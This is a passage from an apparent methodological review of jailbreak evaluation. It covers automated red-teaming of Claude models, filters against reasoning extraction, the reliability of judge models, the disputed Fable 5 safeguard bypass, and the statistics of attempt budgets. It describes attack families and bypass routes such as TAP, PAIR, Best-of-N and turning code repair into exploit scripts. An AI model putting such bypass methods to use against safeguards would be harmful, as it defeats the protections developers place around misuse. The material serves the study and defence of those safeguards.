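These comparisons use two different measures of time. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many sessions ran at once, while the bounty's 430 hours are the combined working time of several people. If, hypothetically, 50 sessions ran for two days, they would total 2,400 session-hours. Elapsed time still matters for pre-release testing. Anthropic says it may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers may then spend weeks or months on it.

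The experts and Anvil also sent different numbers of messages. In one cybersecurity exercise, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. If this was the exercise with 22 pairings, they averaged about 1,900 requests per pairing. Anvil usually needed 1,000 to 10,000 messages for a task on a protected target, so the experts may often have stopped where Anvil would have continued.

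Anvil's largest advantage over bounty participants was probably its tools and access. It had an attacker model without safeguards and, at least in cybersecurity, a way to probe the classifier's scores. A participant who asked an ordinary commercial model for help would have run into the blocks that stopped up to 97% of Anvil's sessions. Their aims may also have differed, since Anthropic's bounty pays for universal jailbreaks and gives participants little reason to perfect an attack on a single question.

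Anvil therefore compares well with the methods Anthropic had been using, which is what a company needs to know when deciding how to spend its testing budget. The comparison doesn't show whether Claude is a better attacker than a skilled person. Testing that would require giving people the same unprotected model, classifier scores and message limit, and scoring both sides under a definition of success announced beforehand.

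### Measuring improvements to a filter

Anthropic also used Anvil to compare new and old versions of a filter that prevents models from revealing their hidden reasoning. The test tasks came from mathematics, science and programming, and a leak counted only if the amount of reasoning revealed passed a set threshold.

Running Anvil from scratch on every version took about a day, so the researchers assembled 79 sessions, each pairing a task with an approach that had already worked. Running these sessions instead took about three hours and ranked the versions in the same order. This method falls between static replay and a free search, because Anvil started from a known approach but could adapt it to the new filter.

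The measure was the number of requests Anvil needed before half the sessions had produced a substantial leak. Unlike an average, it remains usable when some sessions never succeed. But it depends only on when the 40th of 79 sessions succeeds, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. Every session also began with a known approach, so the sessions could miss a weakness that only a new kind of attack would reveal.

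The researchers then compared this adaptive test with static replay and with attempts by real users:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Static replay: share of attacks that the filter missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive test on Opus 5.5: requests until half the sessions succeed | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive test on Fable 5.1: requests until half the sessions succeed | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Real traffic on Opus 5: success rate of extraction | 18.6% | 8.1% |
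| Real traffic on Fable 5.1: success rate of extraction | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. On static replay, the filter's miss rate fell by a factor of almost 80, while an adaptive attacker needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. Real users trying to extract reasoning from Opus 5 still succeeded 8.1% of the time, so in that case static replay greatly overstated the filter's effectiveness. The adaptive test cannot be compared directly with real traffic for Opus, because the test used Opus 5.5 and the traffic figures are for Opus 5.

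The traffic figures are valuable because few jailbreak studies have any evidence from real use, but they are hard to interpret. The 33.8% success rate must be a share of the requests to Fable 5.1 that Anthropic identified as extraction attempts, so it leaves out any attempt that went unnoticed. It also depends on who was attacking. If the most skilled attackers gave up or lost their accounts, the rate would fall even with the same filter. The 0% rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since no successes in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and no successes in 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1%.

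Anthropic warns that it improved its defences in several other ways over the same period, so the fall in successful extraction cannot all be due to Anvil. It claims only that stronger results in Anvil's tests correlated with fewer successes in real traffic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, may describe some of the other changes. Distillation here means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, and hidden reasoning would be especially useful for this. Early evidence suggested that Anthropic's new methods had reduced the amount of data taken this way by around 90 to 99%.

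A correlation across a few filter versions is weak evidence that Anvil's scores predict real attacks, because any two measures that improve over the same months will be correlated. Anthropic could get stronger evidence by giving a new filter to a random half of its accounts first and comparing the two halves, though the other half would be less protected in the meantime.

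## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Anthropic compared outside experts with Anvil. The experts counted 11 successes among their attacks, but Anthropic counted two from the same records because it required the protected model to carry out every step itself. A study has to define success before anyone can assess how reliably a judge recognises it.

### Four meanings of success

When an attacker tries to get the staff password from the shop bot, a study could count any of these outcomes as a success:

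- The bot does not refuse. A friendly reply about choosing strong passwords would count.
- The bot answers on the topic. It gives a password, which it may have made up.
- The answer is correct and useful. It contains the real password.
- The task is complete. An AI agent logs in to a staff account with the password.

Stricter definitions of success usually give lower counts, sometimes much lower. Beutel and colleagues' multi-step attackers, for example, succeeded in only 3% of attempts when a reply had to meet the assigned goal to count.

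The definition of a successful attack should depend on the request and the purpose of the evaluation. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) want judges to check that an answer would work. But they accept that a model should not engage at all with some requests, such as those for making biological weapons, so even a wrong answer breaks the policy. A developer checking compliance with such a policy can therefore count any answer on the topic as a successful attack, while someone estimating how much an attacker gains needs to know whether the answer was correct.

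### How judges work and err

A language-model judge receives the test item, the target's reply and written instructions. It returns a yes or no, or a score that the researchers convert to yes or no at some threshold. Older studies often searched the reply for stock refusal phrases. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts any reply without such a phrase as a success.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on the same human-labelled replies. The HarmBench judge is a classifier trained for this task. The other five are prompting procedures, which Mu ran on the same general model. For example, JailbreakBench asks for a single overall verdict, while JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

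One of the two test sets contained 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that JADES labelled 77 replies as successes, 67 of them correctly, and that JailbreakBench labelled 85, 55 of them correctly. JailbreakBench's total is only 12 too high because its 18 misses offset most of its 30 false alarms. A judge can get the overall success rate roughly right while misjudging many individual replies, and those errors matter to a developer who wants to fix the failures. JADES did best on both test sets. Its developers had created one of them, but not the set of 330.

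Judges can also get the overall rate badly wrong. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general models on 596 replies, of which people had labelled about 270 (45%) harmful. The counts below follow from the published figures:

| Judge | Replies called harmful, of 596 | People agreed | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 (53%) | 263 | 7 |
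| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 (36%) | 175 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 (8%) | 47 | 223 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 (3%) | 16 | 254 |

The same replies would give a success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The general models had at most seven billion parameters, and Gao did not tune the instructions given to them, so larger judges may do much better. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this test set to validate it.

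A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) cites a study by Zhang in which one judge model scored replies to 400 harmful requests under different instructions. The choice of instructions changed the share of replies it called harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as a successful attack. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which reviewers complained that a model judge accepted replies encouraging something malicious as long as they gave no detailed steps. The judge checked for useful help, while the reviewers objected to the encouragement itself. They also found that the judge ignored regional context and was too confident about what was fictional, and clearer instructions might not fix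 these faults.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels of replies to jailbreak attacks and found them little better than chance on average. But the labels covered only replies that another automated judge had already classified as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that make up most replies in an ordinary study and that judges classify easily. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at separating real successes from convincing failures, but not that they are close to chance across all replies.

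They also found that attacks relying on many attempts accumulate false positives. One such method makes up to 10,000 attempts per test item. If a judge mistook one in 10,000 failed attempts for a success, and its errors were independent, that method would have a 63% chance of recording at least one false success on an item where all 10,000 attempts failed. Schwinn and colleagues suggest requiring several successful replies before counting an item as a success.

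### When real successes are rare

False alarms do most damage when few attacks work. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 attempts, 20 truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly passes 5% of the failures:

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

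The study reports a success rate of 6.7%, but the true rate is 2%. Almost three quarters of the reported successes are false, although the judge is right about 95% of the time. False alarms can also hide an improvement. If a new defence cut the real successes from 20 to 10 per 1,000 attempts, the judge would count about 58 instead of 67, so halving the real successes would look like a reduction of 13%.

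A person could read all 67 flagged replies and find the 18 real successes. Finding the two that the judge missed is harder, because they are among the 933 unflagged replies. A random sample of 100 of those would miss both about 80% of the time.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

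Here that gives (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2%. When successes are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the researchers had measured that rate as 4% or 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would have been 3.1% or 0.8%.

Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, suggests a simpler correction: multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. In the example this gives 1.8%, because it removes the false alarms but does not restore the two misses. The correction works only if the precision is measured on the study's own replies. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% in Gao's test, where 45% of replies were harmful. With the error rates from that test, it would flag about 176 of the 1,000 attempts here, and multiplying by 83.5% would give a corrected rate of 14.7%. Gao therefore advises checking a judge against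 human labels from the same data.

### A panel of five judges

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) dealt with false alarms by judging every apparent success again. The study used the HackAgent framework with an uncensored attacker to attack Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 with 7,826 test items in ten categories of harm. A fast scoring model steered the search during each attack. Five models from different companies then reviewed the attempts it had flagged, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four judged the reply harmful.

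The scoring model flagged 6,840 attempts, and the panel confirmed 3,217 of them, or 47%. The table gives the confirmed successes as a share of attempts. For TAP and PAP, each test item was one attempt:

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (explores a tree of revisions) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| PAIR (refines one prompt at a time) | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
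| PAP (rewrites a request once, persuasively) | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| H4RM3L (applies fixed disguises) | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| All confirmed successes | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |

The totals in the last row are not comparable, because Fable 5.1 was tested on only two of the families and the PAIR runs were incomplete. On TAP and PAP combined, the rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

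The panel made the most difference to PAIR's results against Opus 4.8, where it confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged attempts. That implies about 2,150 flagged attempts out of 4,346, so using the scoring model alone would have given a success rate near 49% instead of 7.66%. PAIR ran up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams, which gave the scoring model many chances to produce a false positive on each item.

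However, the panel could not correct all of the scoring model's mistakes. It never reviewed successes that the scoring model had missed, and a false alarm could end an attack before it found a jailbreak that worked. Franco therefore describes the rates as lower bounds.

#### What four out of five means

The judges differed greatly in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, and three others fell between 58% and 66%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted only 20.0%. In most cases, then, a reply needed the votes of all four other judges to pass. Franco published the combined TAP and PAP results for every possible threshold:

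| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best at every threshold, but the order of the other two depends on the voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and much stronger if all five judges must agree. Publishing the whole table, rather than a single headline rate, lets readers see this.

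An earlier version of the study used three judges and required two votes to count an attack as successful. One judge confirmed 99–100% of the cases it reviewed, so in practice one vote from either of the others was enough. That version reported 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5, compared with 1,315 and 620 in the later version. A study should publish how often each judge confirms a success, because a judge that confirms nearly everything provides almost no independent check.

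The comparison with Fable 5.1 has another weakness because Franco used a newer attacker model against it than against the other two. Agreement among five models also cannot replace human labels, and people checked only small samples of the results. Those samples showed that about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge, or a hurried person, who read only the opening would have marked these attacks as failures.

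### Checking whether the answer is right

Most judges don't check whether harmful instructions would work. Wu and colleagues tested this with 154 replies in which models gave a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods labelled between 57.1% and 95.5% of these replies as successful jailbreaks.

The researchers built an alternative called SEAV, which divides a reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and checks whether the steps come in a workable order. A language model then scores how far someone could follow the whole procedure. SEAV still passed 42.2% of the deliberately false answers. Some of those passes may have been correct, because the researchers relied on the models to answer falsely and did not check each answer.

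They also used SEAV to re-examine replies that four public collections had labelled as successes. The sample contained only replies with several ordered steps:

| Collection | Labelled successes | Still successes under SEAV | Reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |

Overall, SEAV rejected 58 of 245 attacks originally labeled successful, or 24%. Published success rates may therefore overstate how much working help attackers get, but these figures do not establish by how much, because nobody independently checked whether SEAV or the original labels were right.

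SEAV's reliability is mixed. It was 91.6% accurate on 262 replies with clear human labels. StrongREJECT, a much simpler judge that rates how specific and convincing a reply is, was 92.0% accurate. But StrongREJECT had also passed 95.5% of the deliberately false answers, so the choice between them depends on whether wrong answers should count as successful attacks. SEAV's results also depend heavily on the model that runs it. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5 reduced the share of false answers that SEAV passed to 18.2%, although Wu and colleagues call their results stable across judge models.

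SEAV can also miss omissions. In a small check, it passed vague procedures that lacked the details someone would need to follow them. Checking 1,000 replies costs about $200, so a large study might use SEAV only on replies that a cheaper judge has already flagged.

### Grading severity

A yes-or-no verdict treats a trivial slip and a complete attack plan alike. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

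- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

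The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can already do, so the same behaviour can receive different grades at different times. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would be graded CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

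This makes the scale useful for deciding which reports need urgent attention, but it is a poor measure of whether a filter works. A jailbreak's grade could fall just because another company released a capable model with weaker safeguards. A study that reports severity should therefore give the date and name the tools it used for comparison.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, grades the request and the reply separately. Graders score the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent request look malicious. They then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. They rate a working scanner as a medium-level finding if the user asked for it to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a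 target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

The two systems can rate the same reply differently. If a user names a victim and the model supplies a working copy of a well-known attack, Scale AI's method would seem to rate the reply critical. Anthropic's scale could rate it CJS-0, because the attacker could have found the same code elsewhere.

Separate scores are especially helpful in automated studies, where the judge is usually given the harmful test item but the target receives only the attacker's disguised version. A reply can then count as a success even though the message that prompted it looked harmless. Scale AI's graders handle one form of this problem by scoring whole conversations, so three partial answers that together make a working tool count as providing the tool.

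### Was the Fable 5 bypass a jailbreak?

The definition of a jailbreak had immediate consequences in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

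In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, security expert Katie Moussouris described a report she had read at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that this "is not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need a model to do this kind of work.

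People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a different account, telling Axios that a jailbreak had allowed Fable to write "proofs of concept", or code that demonstrates a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, explains that the finding could also concern defenders because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

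Anthropic's position lay between the two. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and the company later classed it as minor. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and said the technique had got past them only within that margin. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

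Each verdict follows from a different definition:

- If a jailbreak is anything that gets a model to do what its filters normally block, the finding was a jailbreak.
- If the request must have a harmful purpose, as Moussouris's argument implies, it was not.
- If severity depends on capability gain, it was a jailbreak of little importance, probably CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft scale.

The government's definition is unknown, because Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern. Outsiders also could not check the competing accounts against the report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and she was campaigning against the export controls. Anthropic had an interest in a lenient grade and drew up the severity scale with Amazon and other partners after the event.

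The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The filter therefore inconvenienced users to fix behaviour that Moussouris considered legitimate.

Anthropic applied a stricter definition to another claim that month, after a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what appeared to be forbidden answers from Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, and that persuading the model to continue after a refusal was not enough. By that standard, the "minor" bypass that Amazon found would not have been a jailbreak either. Anthropic also concluded that some of the published answers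 had not come from Fable 5.

### When safeguards interfere with judging

Safeguards can make a judge model refuse its task, just as they can with an attacker model. When Menezes and colleagues tested a Brazilian Portuguese model, the judge refused to score answers to two of the six safety questions, whatever the answers said. The judge's provider returned each refusal as a normal response, not an error, and the software left those questions out of the average. The safety score was therefore based on only four questions, and the team had to correct eight earlier reports.

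The judge refused the same two questions for every model, so every model was still tested on the same set, though it lacked some of the most sensitive material. A filter triggered by the reply would distort the results more, because it would mostly remove real successes.

Other researchers have chosen judges to avoid this problem. Schwinn and colleagues excluded commercial models because submitting harmful text for grading often led to account suspensions. Mu used an uncensored model, and Wu and colleagues chose theirs mainly for low refusal rates. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, found that cautious models could be unsuitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training data. A judge that rarely refuses may still grade inaccurately, so its grades need checking against human labels.

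Filters on the target can also leave the judge with only part of a reply. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, quotes Anthropic's 2025 paper on its output classifiers, which check an answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. The judge may then score the attack as a failure because the reply is incomplete, or as a success because the reply starts promisingly. If the target is the whole product, the judge should score the fragment as it stands, since that is what a user would have received, though it doesn't show what the model would have written next.

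Length limits have the same effect. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens, the word fragments that models process, cut off up to 32% of a model's replies, and they then regenerated all the replies with twice the limit. Gao's judges read only the first 512 tokens of each reply. Any cut is risky when a reply may begin with a refusal and provide the forbidden material later, as in Franco's study.

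Franco's results show how much empty replies can affect a comparison between models. Fable 5 returned some text in only 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 looked much safer when all TAP attempts were counted, with an attack success rate of 5.02%, compared with 8.52% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that received a reply, the rates were almost equal, at 9.74% and 10.13%.

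Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP came mostly from declining to answer. This protects users of the same service, whether the model or a filter withheld the answer. But, as with blocked attackers, the unanswered attempts may have been the most dangerous, so a study should report both rates and record why each reply ended. It should also compare the number of verdicts from the judge with the number of replies sent for judging, which would have revealed the two missing questions in the Brazilian test.

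## Comparing success rates

Two success rates may not be comparable even if the judge never makes a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on rates that measure different quantities or measure the right quantity badly. They compare this to a drug trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one. Such a trial could not show which drug was better, however many patients it enrolled.

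### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the estimate, which is the rate that a study observes on its own test items, from the estimand, which is the underlying probability that the study wants to know. A study might record successes on 40 of 100 items, but its readers care about how the attack would do on other requests of the same kind. To say what "the same kind" means, researchers have to specify what the paper calls a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

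- The success criterion is an exact rule for which replies to a request count as undesirable. A perfect judge would apply it without error.
- The goal distribution is the whole population of forbidden requests that the test items are supposed to represent.
- The conditions are the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints.

Researchers also need an aggregation rule, which turns the results of single attempts into one result per test item. Two common rules lead to different estimands for a request drawn at random from the goal distribution:

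one-shot probability = P(a single reply meets the success criterion)

best-of-K probability = P(at least one of K replies meets the success criterion)

A real study uses a judge to approximate the success criterion and a list of test items to approximate the goal distribution. The paper sets two conditions for a sound comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two estimands support the claim, and measurement validity requires that each observed rate be a sound estimate of its estimand. Confidence intervals can't establish either condition, because they account only for random variation in sampling.

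### Three published comparisons

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of test items against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack. Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings of the target, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG spent 500 steps building its attack and then received a single reply. The comparison is therefore between roughly the best of 392 replies and the only reply GCG got. An attack that works on an item only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these figures don't establish that. A fairer test would also count GCG as successful on an item if any of 392 versions of its attack, taken from the 500 steps, had worked.

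Huang and colleagues also concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies to each of the 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls the randomness of word choice), but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. The added randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above. These changes roughly cancelled out over one attempt, but over 49 attempts even a small chance adds up. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate rose too, so the original conclusion was partly right for that model.

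The third example lacks a proper baseline. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they tried each unmodified request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, with a margin of four points, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the apparent effect of the jailbreak methods could have come from repeated attempts.

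*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with 50 other requests. Llama 2 7B complied with none of the unmodified requests when it answered each one once, but with 50% of them when it answered each one 100 times. An informal check by hand put the second figure at about 42%. Any study that allows its attack many attempts should therefore allow the same number for the unmodified request.

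### The attempt budget

If each attempt on a test item succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attacker has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt and never becomes more skilled, the chance of at least one success still rises from 2% after one attempt to 18% after ten and 91% after 120.

This formula describes a single item. Applying it to an average over many items can give a badly wrong answer, because the average hides how unevenly the successes fall. Consider two hypothetical targets, each tested on 100 items. On the even target, every item has a 2% chance of success per attempt. On the uneven target, four items succeed half the time and the other 96 only once in 10,000 attempts. Both targets have an average of 2% per attempt, but they respond very differently to persistence:

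| Attempts per item | Even target: items broken | Uneven target: items broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 120 | 91% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 13% |

On the uneven target, the attacker breaks the four easy items within a few attempts and then makes almost no progress. For any given average success rate, the attacker breaks the most items when every item has the same rate, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit.

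Real test items can differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five prompt-injection tasks on which attacks against an agent succeeded 57% of the time on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. The actual success rate after 25 attempts was 80%, so all 25 must have failed in roughly a fifth of the cases.

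Extrapolating request by request causes the opposite error. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, estimated a success rate for each request, and used the formula to predict the result of 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, the predictions were too low by an average of 12 percentage points, and none was too high. The calculation used a success rate of zero for any request on which all 100 attempts had failed, although some such requests succeed once in several hundred attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the predicted rate was 77% and the true rate was 93%.

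Feng and colleagues did much better by estimating the whole spread of difficulty. They assumed that the items' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, a result after n attempts predicts the result after a larger number N:

share unbroken after N ≈ share unbroken after n × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α is smaller when more items are nearly impossible. If α were 0.4, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 would reduce the unbroken share by a factor of 2.5, such as from 40% to 16%. This method cut the average error from 12 points to 1.7. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the attack doesn't change, so an attacker that learns from the replies could do better than predicted.

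Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had earlier explained why the average changes so slowly. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any single item, but a small group of extremely hard items slows the change in the average. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the jailbreak data they analysed, because every request worked on it within the budget, so no such group remained.

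#### When the order changes

Some attacks succeed quickly on easy items and then stall, while others keep gaining, so the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many calls to the target a study allows. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of calls. After five calls on Llama 3.1 8B, the tree-search method TAP had broken 60.5% of items, and Best-of-N, which samples random variants of a request, had broken 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

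Attacks that call the target equally often can still differ in total computation. ReNeLLM, the most successful of the 11 attacks, broke 98.7% of items on average and needed only about four target calls per item, but it called its attacker model many times. PAIR generally needed more target calls and far fewer attacker calls. No attack driven by a language model needed the fewest calls of both kinds. He et al. treat target calls as the main budget because every attack must make them and providers limit and monitor them. A team that runs an open target on its own computers may care more about total computation.

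Success rates depend on how the attempts are arranged as well as how many there are. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found a success rate of 64% for an attack that rewrites requests and 32% for another attack, DeepInception, when the first could collect up to 25 replies per item and DeepInception only one. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The rewriting attack had also gone from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. For attacks that hold a conversation, *MT-JailBench* (2026) therefore limits retries and restarts as well as the total number of interactions.

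*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for a budget of 120 samples per test item. Its method succeeded on an average of 72.4% of items, compared with 55.9% for the same attackers without it. Both averages cover 12 pairings of attacker and target, with the same items, judge and number of samples, so extra samples do not explain the difference. However, the budget counts only the attacker's prompts and omits the method's additional computation. Without the method, the attackers averaged about 8.5% with a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success on every item, the rate after 120 attempts would have been almost 100% rather than 55.9%.

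### What else has to match

Two attacks should be compared on the same test items, preferably ones that were not used to develop either attack. The items must also be requests that the target model ought to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests that Chu and colleagues had filed under "political activities". Answering one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would have, and answering the other two clearly would not have. The success rate of over 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

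Comparing topics is harder still, because the items for one topic may be easier. Hagendorff and colleagues recorded more top scores for cybercrime than for drugs, but the difference could come from how they wrote the items. If the items were a fair sample of what real users ask, the comparison would at least show how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

The researchers must give the target the same system prompt, filters, temperature and length limit in both tests, and count blocked attempts the same way. Temperature alone changed the best-of-49 rate in the rerun of Huang and colleagues' experiment.

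Most studies need to use the same judge on both sides of a comparison, but this is not enough, because the judge may make different kinds of errors on each side. In a hypothetical case from Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreaks truly succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. Its errors are mostly false alarms on one target and more often missed successes on the other. The study would therefore report success rates of 60% and 46% for two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real example, in which two judges often mistook a harmless way that Claude 2.1 responded for a jailbreak but rarely made that mistake with other models.

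The choice of judge can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, and the one with the highest success rate under a keyword judge (96.0%) had the lowest under a language-model judge (2.7%). Comparing rates across papers is harder still because definitions of success may differ. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites a survey that found no consensus on how to judge it.

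The stopping rule has its largest effect on rates per attempt. Suppose attempts on one item succeed half the time, attempts on another never succeed, and the attacker can make up to ten attempts on each. If it makes all ten, about five of the 20 attempts succeed, or 25%. If it stops after its first success, it makes about two attempts on the first item and ten on the second, so about one attempt in 12 succeeds, or 8%. The rate per item is about 50% in both cases, because the attacker almost always succeeds on the first item and never on the second.

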